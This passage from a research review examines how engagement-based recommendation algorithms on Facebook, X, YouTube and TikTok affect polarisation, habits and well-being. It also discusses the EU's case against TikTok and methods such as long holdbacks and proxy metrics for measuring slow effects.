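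The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's opinions. The researchers assigned the recommendations at random, so differences in prior taste can't have hidden a large effect, but the research may have missed small ones. In an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge practical limits to the effect sizes that academic experiments can detect.

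In another experiment on YouTube, researchers steered the recommendations towards news and people watched more of it, whereas nudging the users themselves had no observable effect. The extra news did not affect political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs or polarisation.

### When shares decide the ranking

In *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026), consumption becomes more extreme without the cause suspected so far, a feed that adapts to one person's history. Everyone sees the same ranking, and nobody's views change.

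In this model, each user has a view on some question, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and each article takes a position on it. Users' views and articles' positions both follow a bell curve centred on the truth. Before clicking, users can see which side an article is on, but not how extreme it is. Most users prefer articles on their own side, and users are more likely to click articles ranked near the top.

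After reading an article, a user may share it. (Sharing here stands for any endorsement, including a like.) Users share only articles within half a standard deviation of their own view, and many never share at all. In the simplest version, the probability that someone is the sharing type is

1 − e^(−z²/2),

where z is the distance, in standard deviations, between their view and the line that divides the two sides. The probability is zero for someone exactly on the line, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

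The platform gives an article one point per click, plus η extra points if the reader also shares it, and ranks articles by total points. The table applies these formulas to a case in which the truth lies on the dividing line and users would choose their own side three times out of four if ranking had no influence.

| Article's distance from the centre | Shares per 100 clicks | Points per 100 clicks, η = 0 | Points per 100 clicks, η = 10 |
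|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 100 | 115 |
| 1 standard deviation | 12.6 | 100 | 226 |
| 2 standard deviations | 7.3 | 100 | 173 |

When only clicks count, all three articles get the same number of points per click. At η = 10, the article one standard deviation out gets nearly twice as many points per click as the central one, so it rises in the ranking, gets more clicks and accumulates still more points. The article two standard deviations out gets fewer shares because fewer readers hold views close to it, but it also outscores the central one.

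Germano and colleagues prove that a higher η increases engagement but also moves what people read further from the truth and widens the difference between what the two sides read. If the platform also personalises the ranking by giving less weight to the other side's clicks and shares, engagement and the difference between the sides increase further, while the average distance from the truth stays the same.

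Moderate users in this model read more extreme articles because of what other people share, so studying their own histories would not reveal the cause. Germano and colleagues compare the problem to pollution and propose a tax on shares. With a tax of τ per share, the platform maximises engagement minus τ times the number of shares, so it chooses a lower η.

The result about misinformation depends on whether the truth is in the middle. If it is, any move towards the extremes takes readers further from it. But if one side is right, promoting articles on both sides could bring some readers closer to the truth.

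### Facebook in 2018 and 2020

Facebook changed its ranking in early 2018 to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions", giving shares and reactions more weight relative to clicks. In the model, this is a rise in η. Germano and colleagues used surveys from Italy and the United States to compare people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information with people who did not. If the proportion with extreme views rose from 20% to 26% in the first group and from 18% to 20% in the second, the method would attribute the extra four percentage points to the update.

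Those figures are invented, but the real survey results changed in the same direction. After the update, users became significantly more likely than non-users to report extreme positions, and their dislike of the other side also grew relative to that of non-users. The rise in extremism seems to have taken some time to appear.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The update also made rankings more personalised, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of shares. People who get their politics from Facebook also differ from those who don't. Italy held a general election in March 2018, which might have made the two groups diverge under any algorithm.

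It also conflicts with randomised experiments that Meta and outside academics ran over three months around the 2020 US election. As Germano and colleagues recount, Facebook's ranked feed showed people more content from like-minded sources and less from moderate ones than a chronological feed did. Removing reshared posts increased exposure to moderate sources and reduced clicks on partisan news. Neither the chronological feed nor the removal of reshared posts had a significant effect on political attitudes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites another experiment in which reducing like-minded content also left attitudes unchanged.

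Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may be too short for an experiment to show an effect, and that changing the feeds of a few users misses effects on the whole population. If one user in a thousand gets a different ranking, the other 999 still determine which posts spread. Both explanations are plausible, but they could be used to explain away almost any null result. For the effect on an individual over a few months, the experiments are much better evidence than the surveys.

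### What X's feed amplifies

On X, users can choose between For You, the algorithmic feed, and Following, a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. Research on the platform when it was Twitter doesn't suggest that the algorithm cut people off from opposing views. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes an experiment by Huszár and colleagues on about two million users, in which the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones but did not appear to amplify extreme groups. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) notes that Milli and colleagues found no ideological filter bubble, although the algorithmic feed contained more hostility towards opponents.

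The same paper describes an experiment in which Twitter's ranking lowered the share of toxic posts among those people saw but raised the total number of toxic posts they saw. For example, a user who goes from seeing 100 posts, 2% of them toxic, to seeing 200 posts, 1.5% of them toxic, sees three toxic posts instead of two.

More recent work on X finds that its algorithm amplifies hostile content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares the For You and Following feeds using AI agents in place of human users. Toxic content was 39.2% more common in For You than in Following, polarising content 32.3% more common and political content 14.2% more common. The algorithm amplified toxic content by 80.3% for left-leaning users but had no significant effect for right-leaning users. It also showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning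 content, but showed right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content, so only the right-leaning users' feeds looked somewhat like filter bubbles.

In August 2026, Ziv Epstein of Stanford University and colleagues published a study of 715 American X users in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Ifeng's *Stanford Study: X's Algorithm Prioritises "Anger-Inciting" Content* (2026) reports that participants completed a survey about their values and installed a browser extension that collected both of their feeds. The algorithm tended to show people posts that conflicted with their values. People replied to these posts, and the algorithm learned from the replies to show them more. Gault's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the effect was stronger among Democrats.

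This fits what outsiders know about X's ranking formula. The 2023 weights counted a reply as much as 27 likes, so a post that 2% of users would reply to scored higher than one that half would like. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender showed people posts from the opposing political side because this made those people easier to engage later. X's formula can favour such posts without planning ahead, because an angry reply counts as engagement.

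People choose whom to follow, so almost any feed that included strangers would match their values less well than the Following feed does, even if it chose posts at random. The role of replies is therefore stronger evidence against the ranking than the mismatch in values alone. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that X had adjusted the algorithm after the results came out and that it now recommends about a tenth as much of this content.

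These comparisons between feeds do not show whether the feed changes the user. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several current issues. Those who switched in the other direction showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected party identification or dislike of the other side.

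The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off. The list of accounts someone follows is part of their state, and it outlasts the recommendations that shaped it. The Facebook experiments mostly took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. Such an experiment can show no effect even if the algorithm affected those people when they first encountered it.

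### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of breaching the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), describes a feed that recommends more of whatever type of content a user interacts with. The Commission considers this harmful when the repeated content concerns, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. It preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk or take effective measures against it.

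Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials said they obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They said they chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They kept their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

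A feed that shows more of what people watch might simply be following demand, so that pattern alone doesn't prove a rabbit hole. The allegation about users who try to get out is more telling. According to European Commission officials, refreshing TikTok's For You feed helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). If that is right, the recommender keeps serving content that people have explicitly refused, which their considered preferences can't explain.

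The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

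As Isola notes, TikTok acknowledges in its 2025 risk report that recommendations may narrow what people see and that repeated viewing of permitted content can harm well-being. TikTok describes software that breaks up runs of similar videos, but doesn't state how much repetition the software allows. It cites removals of videos that broke its rules as evidence that the remaining risk is only medium. Isola points out that those figures don't measure the software's effect, because the software deals with videos that don't break the rules.

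### What a null result rules out

The experiments by Liu and colleagues make it unlikely that 23 minutes of slanted recommendations have a large effect on most people's politics, but they don't rule out small effects that build up over time. An experiment with 1,000 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. It would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.02.

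Whether such a small effect matters depends on how long it lasts. If each session shifts someone's views by e, and a fraction h of the accumulated shift survives until the next session, the total approaches

e / (1 − h).

With e = 0.02, the total is a negligible 0.04 standard deviations if half of the shift survives, but 1 standard deviation if 98% survives. A single session would look the same in both cases.

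The three-month experiments on Facebook are harder to discount. With one session a day and h = 0.98, about 84% of the eventual shift would occur within 90 days, and a large experiment would detect it. If people's views depended on continued exposure, removing the algorithm for 90 days would undo the same proportion of the shift. The results are therefore evidence against effects that build up and fade over weeks, but much weaker evidence against effects that take years or that last because people have changed whom they follow.

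Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If 2% of users moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations. Heavy users are the obvious candidates, because they see far more recommendations and give the system far more data. A Commission official spoke of chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos, which is far more exposure than a 23-minute session provides.

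The evidence on heavy users is mixed. On YouTube, the people who watched the most partisan videos got the mildest recommendations relative to what they chose. But Facebook's experiment with borderline nudity suggests that the heaviest viewers had been getting more of it than they wanted. Political results may also be a poor guide to effects on mental health, because most adults have held their political opinions for years, whereas a teenager's feelings about their body may be much easier to change.

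TikTok may already have better data on this. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that the company had withheld some design changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The changes were meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how far the changes reduced repetition and whether heavy users benefited most. The control group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case can't establish what the recommendations caused, but it is a strong reason not to withhold a safeguard merely to measure its effect.

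## Evidence on habit, self-control and slow effects

Comparing TikTok's control group with everyone else could show whether a safeguard changed what people watched, but not whether months of use had changed the viewers themselves. Many of the models explain such changes with a habit stock, which viewing logs don't record. Researchers can look for one by changing how much people use an app for a few weeks, then ending the intervention and checking whether use returns immediately to its old level.

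### Paying people to use their phones less

In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tracked the phone use of 1,933 American adults, who installed software that checked every five seconds which app was on their screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

A random quarter of participants could earn a bonus for cutting down during one three-week period. The bonus was $2.50 for each hour they cut, up to $150, and they learned about it three weeks before the period started.

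| Three-week period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Before the payments | −5 minutes |
| During the payments | −56 minutes |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

The 56-minute drop was 39% of the control group's use. The effect then faded gradually, as it would if people had a habit stock. In the researchers' model, use x adds to the stock s, and a fraction h of the total survives into the next period:

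s(next) = h·(s + x).

Each unit of stock raises use by w. Cutting use by 56 minutes lowers the next period's stock by 56h and its use by 56hw. This second reduction should equal 19 minutes. In the period after that, both cuts still reduce the stock, so w·(56h² + 19h) should equal 12 minutes. Solving the two equations gives h of about 0.30 and w of about 1.15. With these values, the after-effect shrinks by a little over a third every three weeks.

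This is good evidence that something carries over from one month to the next, but it concerns total time on six apps. Someone who watched less YouTube for three weeks might return to the same mix of comedy and cricket. The experiment therefore doesn't test for a separate habit stock for each content type, which the models with several types require.

The carry-over may also have causes other than ordinary habit. Allcott and colleagues mention that people might lose touch with online friends or forget what they had learned about an app. The feeds could also have changed, since the apps had less recent data on people who had cut back.

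### Limits that people set for themselves

The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so participants could not raise a limit to keep watching that day, but most could postpone one, some only after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Limits were optional, but 78% still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks. Over twelve weeks, the tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

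On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that many of them knew they had some present bias.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, which is about twice the effect of the limits. The doubling comes from the habit stock. The limits cut use by 24 minutes in the first three weeks. Lower use reduces the stock, which reduces use further, and so on. In the long run, this multiplies the initial effect by

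1 / (1 − w·h/(1 − h)),

or about 2.

The doubling to 31% is the least secure part of the estimate, because it depends on a model that fits part of the data poorly. The experiment measured the 16% reduction directly. The model predicts that the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 41 in the last three, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits faded, or that habits respond differently to payments and to limits. On the other hand, they assume that the tool removed all temptation, and most of their alternative assumptions give estimates above 31%.

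Participants understood the habit better than they acted on it. They predicted quite accurately that the bonus would keep their use down after it ended. Someone who fully accounted for the habit would also have cut down before the bonus began, to make the paid weeks easier. The model predicts an early cut of 16 minutes a day for such a person, but the actual cut in the second half of the waiting period was about 2 minutes and could have been due to chance. This weakens the case for models in which wary users restrain a platform, because those models assume that users act on their foresight.

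Allcott and colleagues could not estimate the direct effect of the habit stock on well-being, the number m missing from the cricket platform's logs, so whether the habit was good or bad for people remains open. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

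### What has changed since 2020

In a policy brief of June 2026, Allcott and colleagues still base their estimate of habit on the 2020 experiment, which took place early in the pandemic, included only adults, and came before short videos spread across most platforms. The newer experiments on quitting that they discuss measure well-being, not habit. In one, an additional five weeks off Facebook or Instagram raised an index of well-being by about 0.05 standard deviations. Xu and colleagues estimated habit from short-video logs in 2026, but only within a single session.

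According to the brief, the effect also varies widely between people. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The average of 48 minutes therefore describes few people well, and a platform that used it to set one time limit for everyone would restrict many people who have no self-control problem.

### Regret and lost time

Some researchers have looked for these differences among people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), many of whom describe "time blindness", or difficulty perceiving and keeping track of time. *r/ADHD* (2026) analyses what members of an online ADHD community write about managing their time around digital technology. Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon used six interviews to develop a theory of how personalised recommendations make self-regulation harder for people with ADHD and so harm their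 relationships. Such accounts can help researchers decide what to measure, but they can't show whether people without ADHD lose less time.

Comparative studies give a more complicated picture. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD* (2025) tested 135 people on "dark patterns", design tricks that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. The two groups did not differ significantly in recognising the tricks, and those with ADHD avoided some of them more often. PsyPost's *Cognitive deficits underlying ADHD do not explain the link* describes a study of 109 young adults, mostly women. Participants with more ADHD symptoms reported more problematic social media use, but measures of impulse control, sensitivity to reward and sense of time did not explain the link.

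Heavy use might also worsen ADHD symptoms. HealthDay's *Problematic social media use linked to worsening of ADHD symptoms* (2026) reports on 11,286 young people whom researchers assessed every year from the age of 9 or 10. After years in which a young person reported more problematic use than usual, their parents tended to report more ADHD symptoms. Comparing each person with themselves over time rules out stable differences between people as the explanation, but a bad year at school could still cause both the problematic use and the symptoms. A one-time survey comparing people with and without ADHD can't separate these explanations at all.

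Self-reports are especially unreliable here, because people who lose track of time are poor judges of how much they lost. Regret is also hard to recall accurately days later. For a week, *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) asked 21 people, mostly undergraduates, about regret when they finished social media sessions, while their phones logged which apps they used. This should reduce memory errors, though being asked about regret several times a day could change how people scroll.

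Self-reports contain some information. In the 2020 experiment, the bonus and the limits improved later survey answers two to three times as much for people who had said at the start that they wanted to cut down as for others. The effects on recorded use also seemed larger for them, but less clearly.

### A reminder to sleep that kept people awake

Allcott and colleagues treat the apps as fixed in their model. But in the sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues, the recommender's response to users may have mattered more than users' response to the reminder.

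The platform, one of the largest short-video services in China, has more than 400 million daily users. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded bedtime reminders of under 30 seconds, which the platform boosted for a random 10% of users from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The boost stopped for each user once one clip had appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical day's feed.

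Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treated users got a reminder clip, compared with 2.3% of the others. The increases of 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in total use are averages over the whole treated group, most of whom never got a clip. If the clips caused the entire difference, the users who got one because of the boost increased their late-night use by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's late-night use. The increase relative to their own earlier use was probably smaller, because people who open the app after 1 a.m. use it more at night than the average user.

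Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use stayed just under 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the researchers' explanation, the system doesn't update its policy for every small piece of evidence. Suppose a user would most enjoy a feed with 50% celebrity content, but the system's estimate is 30%. Because it shows so little of this content, a normal week's data move the estimate only to 32%. If the system changes the feed only when the estimate moves by more than five percentage points, the feed stays the same. The campaign produces more informative data, which move the estimate to 40%, so the system changes the feed and keeps the change after the campaign ends. In the paper's model, match quality is 1 minus the squared gap between the feed and the user's taste,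 so it rises from 0.96 to 0.99.

An analyst who assumed a fixed algorithm would ask only whether people obey the reminder. A few may have, since late-night use fell by about 2% among people who had not used the app at night in the previous week, though this could be chance. But if a reminder persuaded someone to stop two minutes earlier, and their response to it led to a feed that held them for five minutes longer, their use would rise by three minutes when the analyst had predicted a fall of two.

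### Did the feed change, or the people?

Luo and colleagues' main rival explanation is that the clips worked as advertisements, making people keener on celebrities and related subjects. To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommendations watched.

Retraining should change what the system recommends, while advertising should make people watch a larger share of the celebrity-related videos they are offered. Across 38 categories, recommendations shifted towards those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before the campaign. The share of recommended videos that people watched rose in almost every category, and the rise had no clear relation to celebrity content. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking doesn't control, did not change. These results favour retraining over advertising as the explanation, though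 the researchers don't rule advertising out completely.

Some details fit their account less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, compared with 3.9% for gaming videos and 2.5% for anime. If the system had discovered a taste for celebrities, one would expect celebrity videos to gain the most.

Perhaps the campaign left some users in the habit of staying up late, and games and anime are what people watch at that hour. Luo and colleagues argue against habit because it would repeat old viewing patterns, but a new habit of watching late could change what people watch. Live-stream viewing did not rise, which counts against this idea, since people who stayed up would probably have watched some live streams too.

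The category results are also less precise than they look, because the daily analysis appears to treat several days from one user as independent observations. In that analysis, the rise in total use during the campaign is more than 12 standard errors from zero, but with one observation per user it is fewer than 5. The evidence of a rise is still clear, but some of the small shifts between categories might not be statistically significant after the same correction. The researchers also expected the largest gains in celebrity content among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. The estimates have that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

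The platform could have identified the cause by deleting the campaign week's data for a random half of the treated users before it next updated the system. If late-night use had then returned to normal in that half but stayed high in the other, the cause would have been what the system had learned that week. If it had stayed equally high in both halves, the cause would have been a change in the users themselves.

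### Measuring effects that take months

The most direct way to measure a slow effect is a long holdback, in which a platform keeps a small random group on the old version for months or years, as Netflix does. The holdback needs to run longer when the state changes more slowly. By Allcott and colleagues' estimates, a permanent change in how tempting an app is would have about half of its eventual effect on use in the first three weeks and 87% by the fourth three-week period. The taste for hip-hop in the earlier example would take years to change.

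Holdbacks have two common weaknesses. First, some users leave. If a new version drives away one user in ten and the rest watch 5% more, viewing per remaining user rises by 5% but total viewing falls by 5.5%. Analysts therefore need to count everyone assigned to each group, including those who left. Second, both groups often share a recommender, so data from one group can change what the other sees. Luo and colleagues expect that this made their estimates too small.

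A platform can also compare the two groups after the treatment ends by giving both the same version. Any remaining difference can't come from the new version's immediate appeal, but it may still come from data the recommender collected during the test, as in the sleep-reminder experiment. To isolate changes in people, the platform would also have to show both groups the same items.

Both methods are slow, so platforms often rely on a proxy, an early measure that predicts a later outcome. Pinterest, for example, has used saved images to predict return visits. But a proxy that predicts retention well under one policy can predict it badly under another.

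Suppose 80% of new users who watch at least five hours in their first week are still active after six months, compared with 40% of those who watch less. Half of new users reach five hours, so six-month retention is 60%. The platform tries three changes and forecasts retention for each by applying the same two rates to the new share of users who reach five hours.

| Policy | Users who reach five hours | Forecast retention | Actual retention |
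|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Better matching | 70% | 68% | 68% |
| Autoplay | 70% | 68% | 58% |
| Early cricket explainers | 40% | 56% | 67% |

With better matching, more people reach five hours because they find more that they like, and 80% of them stay, as before. With autoplay, just as many people reach five hours, but the additional ones kept watching only because the next video started. They soon get fed up, and 30% of them stay. The explainers reduce viewing in the first week, but many users come to like cricket, so 85% of those who reach five hours and 55% of the rest stay.

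The platform would rate autoplay as highly as better matching and reject the explainers, although autoplay reduces retention and the explainers raise it by seven percentage points. More data from the current policy wouldn't help, because the 80% and 40% figures are already exactly right for that policy. The forecast works only if people with the same first-week viewing are equally likely to stay whichever policy produced that viewing. A policy can break this condition by changing habits, tastes or satisfaction in ways that first-week viewing doesn't capture.

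Raw views are also a flawed proxy because, as Guo, Lee and Tong (2026) point out in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, views and clicks mix an item's quality with how prominently the platform displays it and how many people it reaches. Their framework, which Netflix uses, instead estimates how much engagement would have followed without a particular title or model decision. This better measures what a recommendation caused, but autoplay does cause the extra viewing in the example, so the forecast would still be wrong.

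A platform can check a proxy by seeing whether the changes that raised it in earlier experiments also raised retention months later. The agreement between two-week and two-month decisions at Netflix is a check of this kind, over a fairly short period. But if all the earlier experiments had improved matching, the proxy would pass the check and then fail on the platform's first test of autoplay. For a new kind of change, the platform still needs a long holdback.
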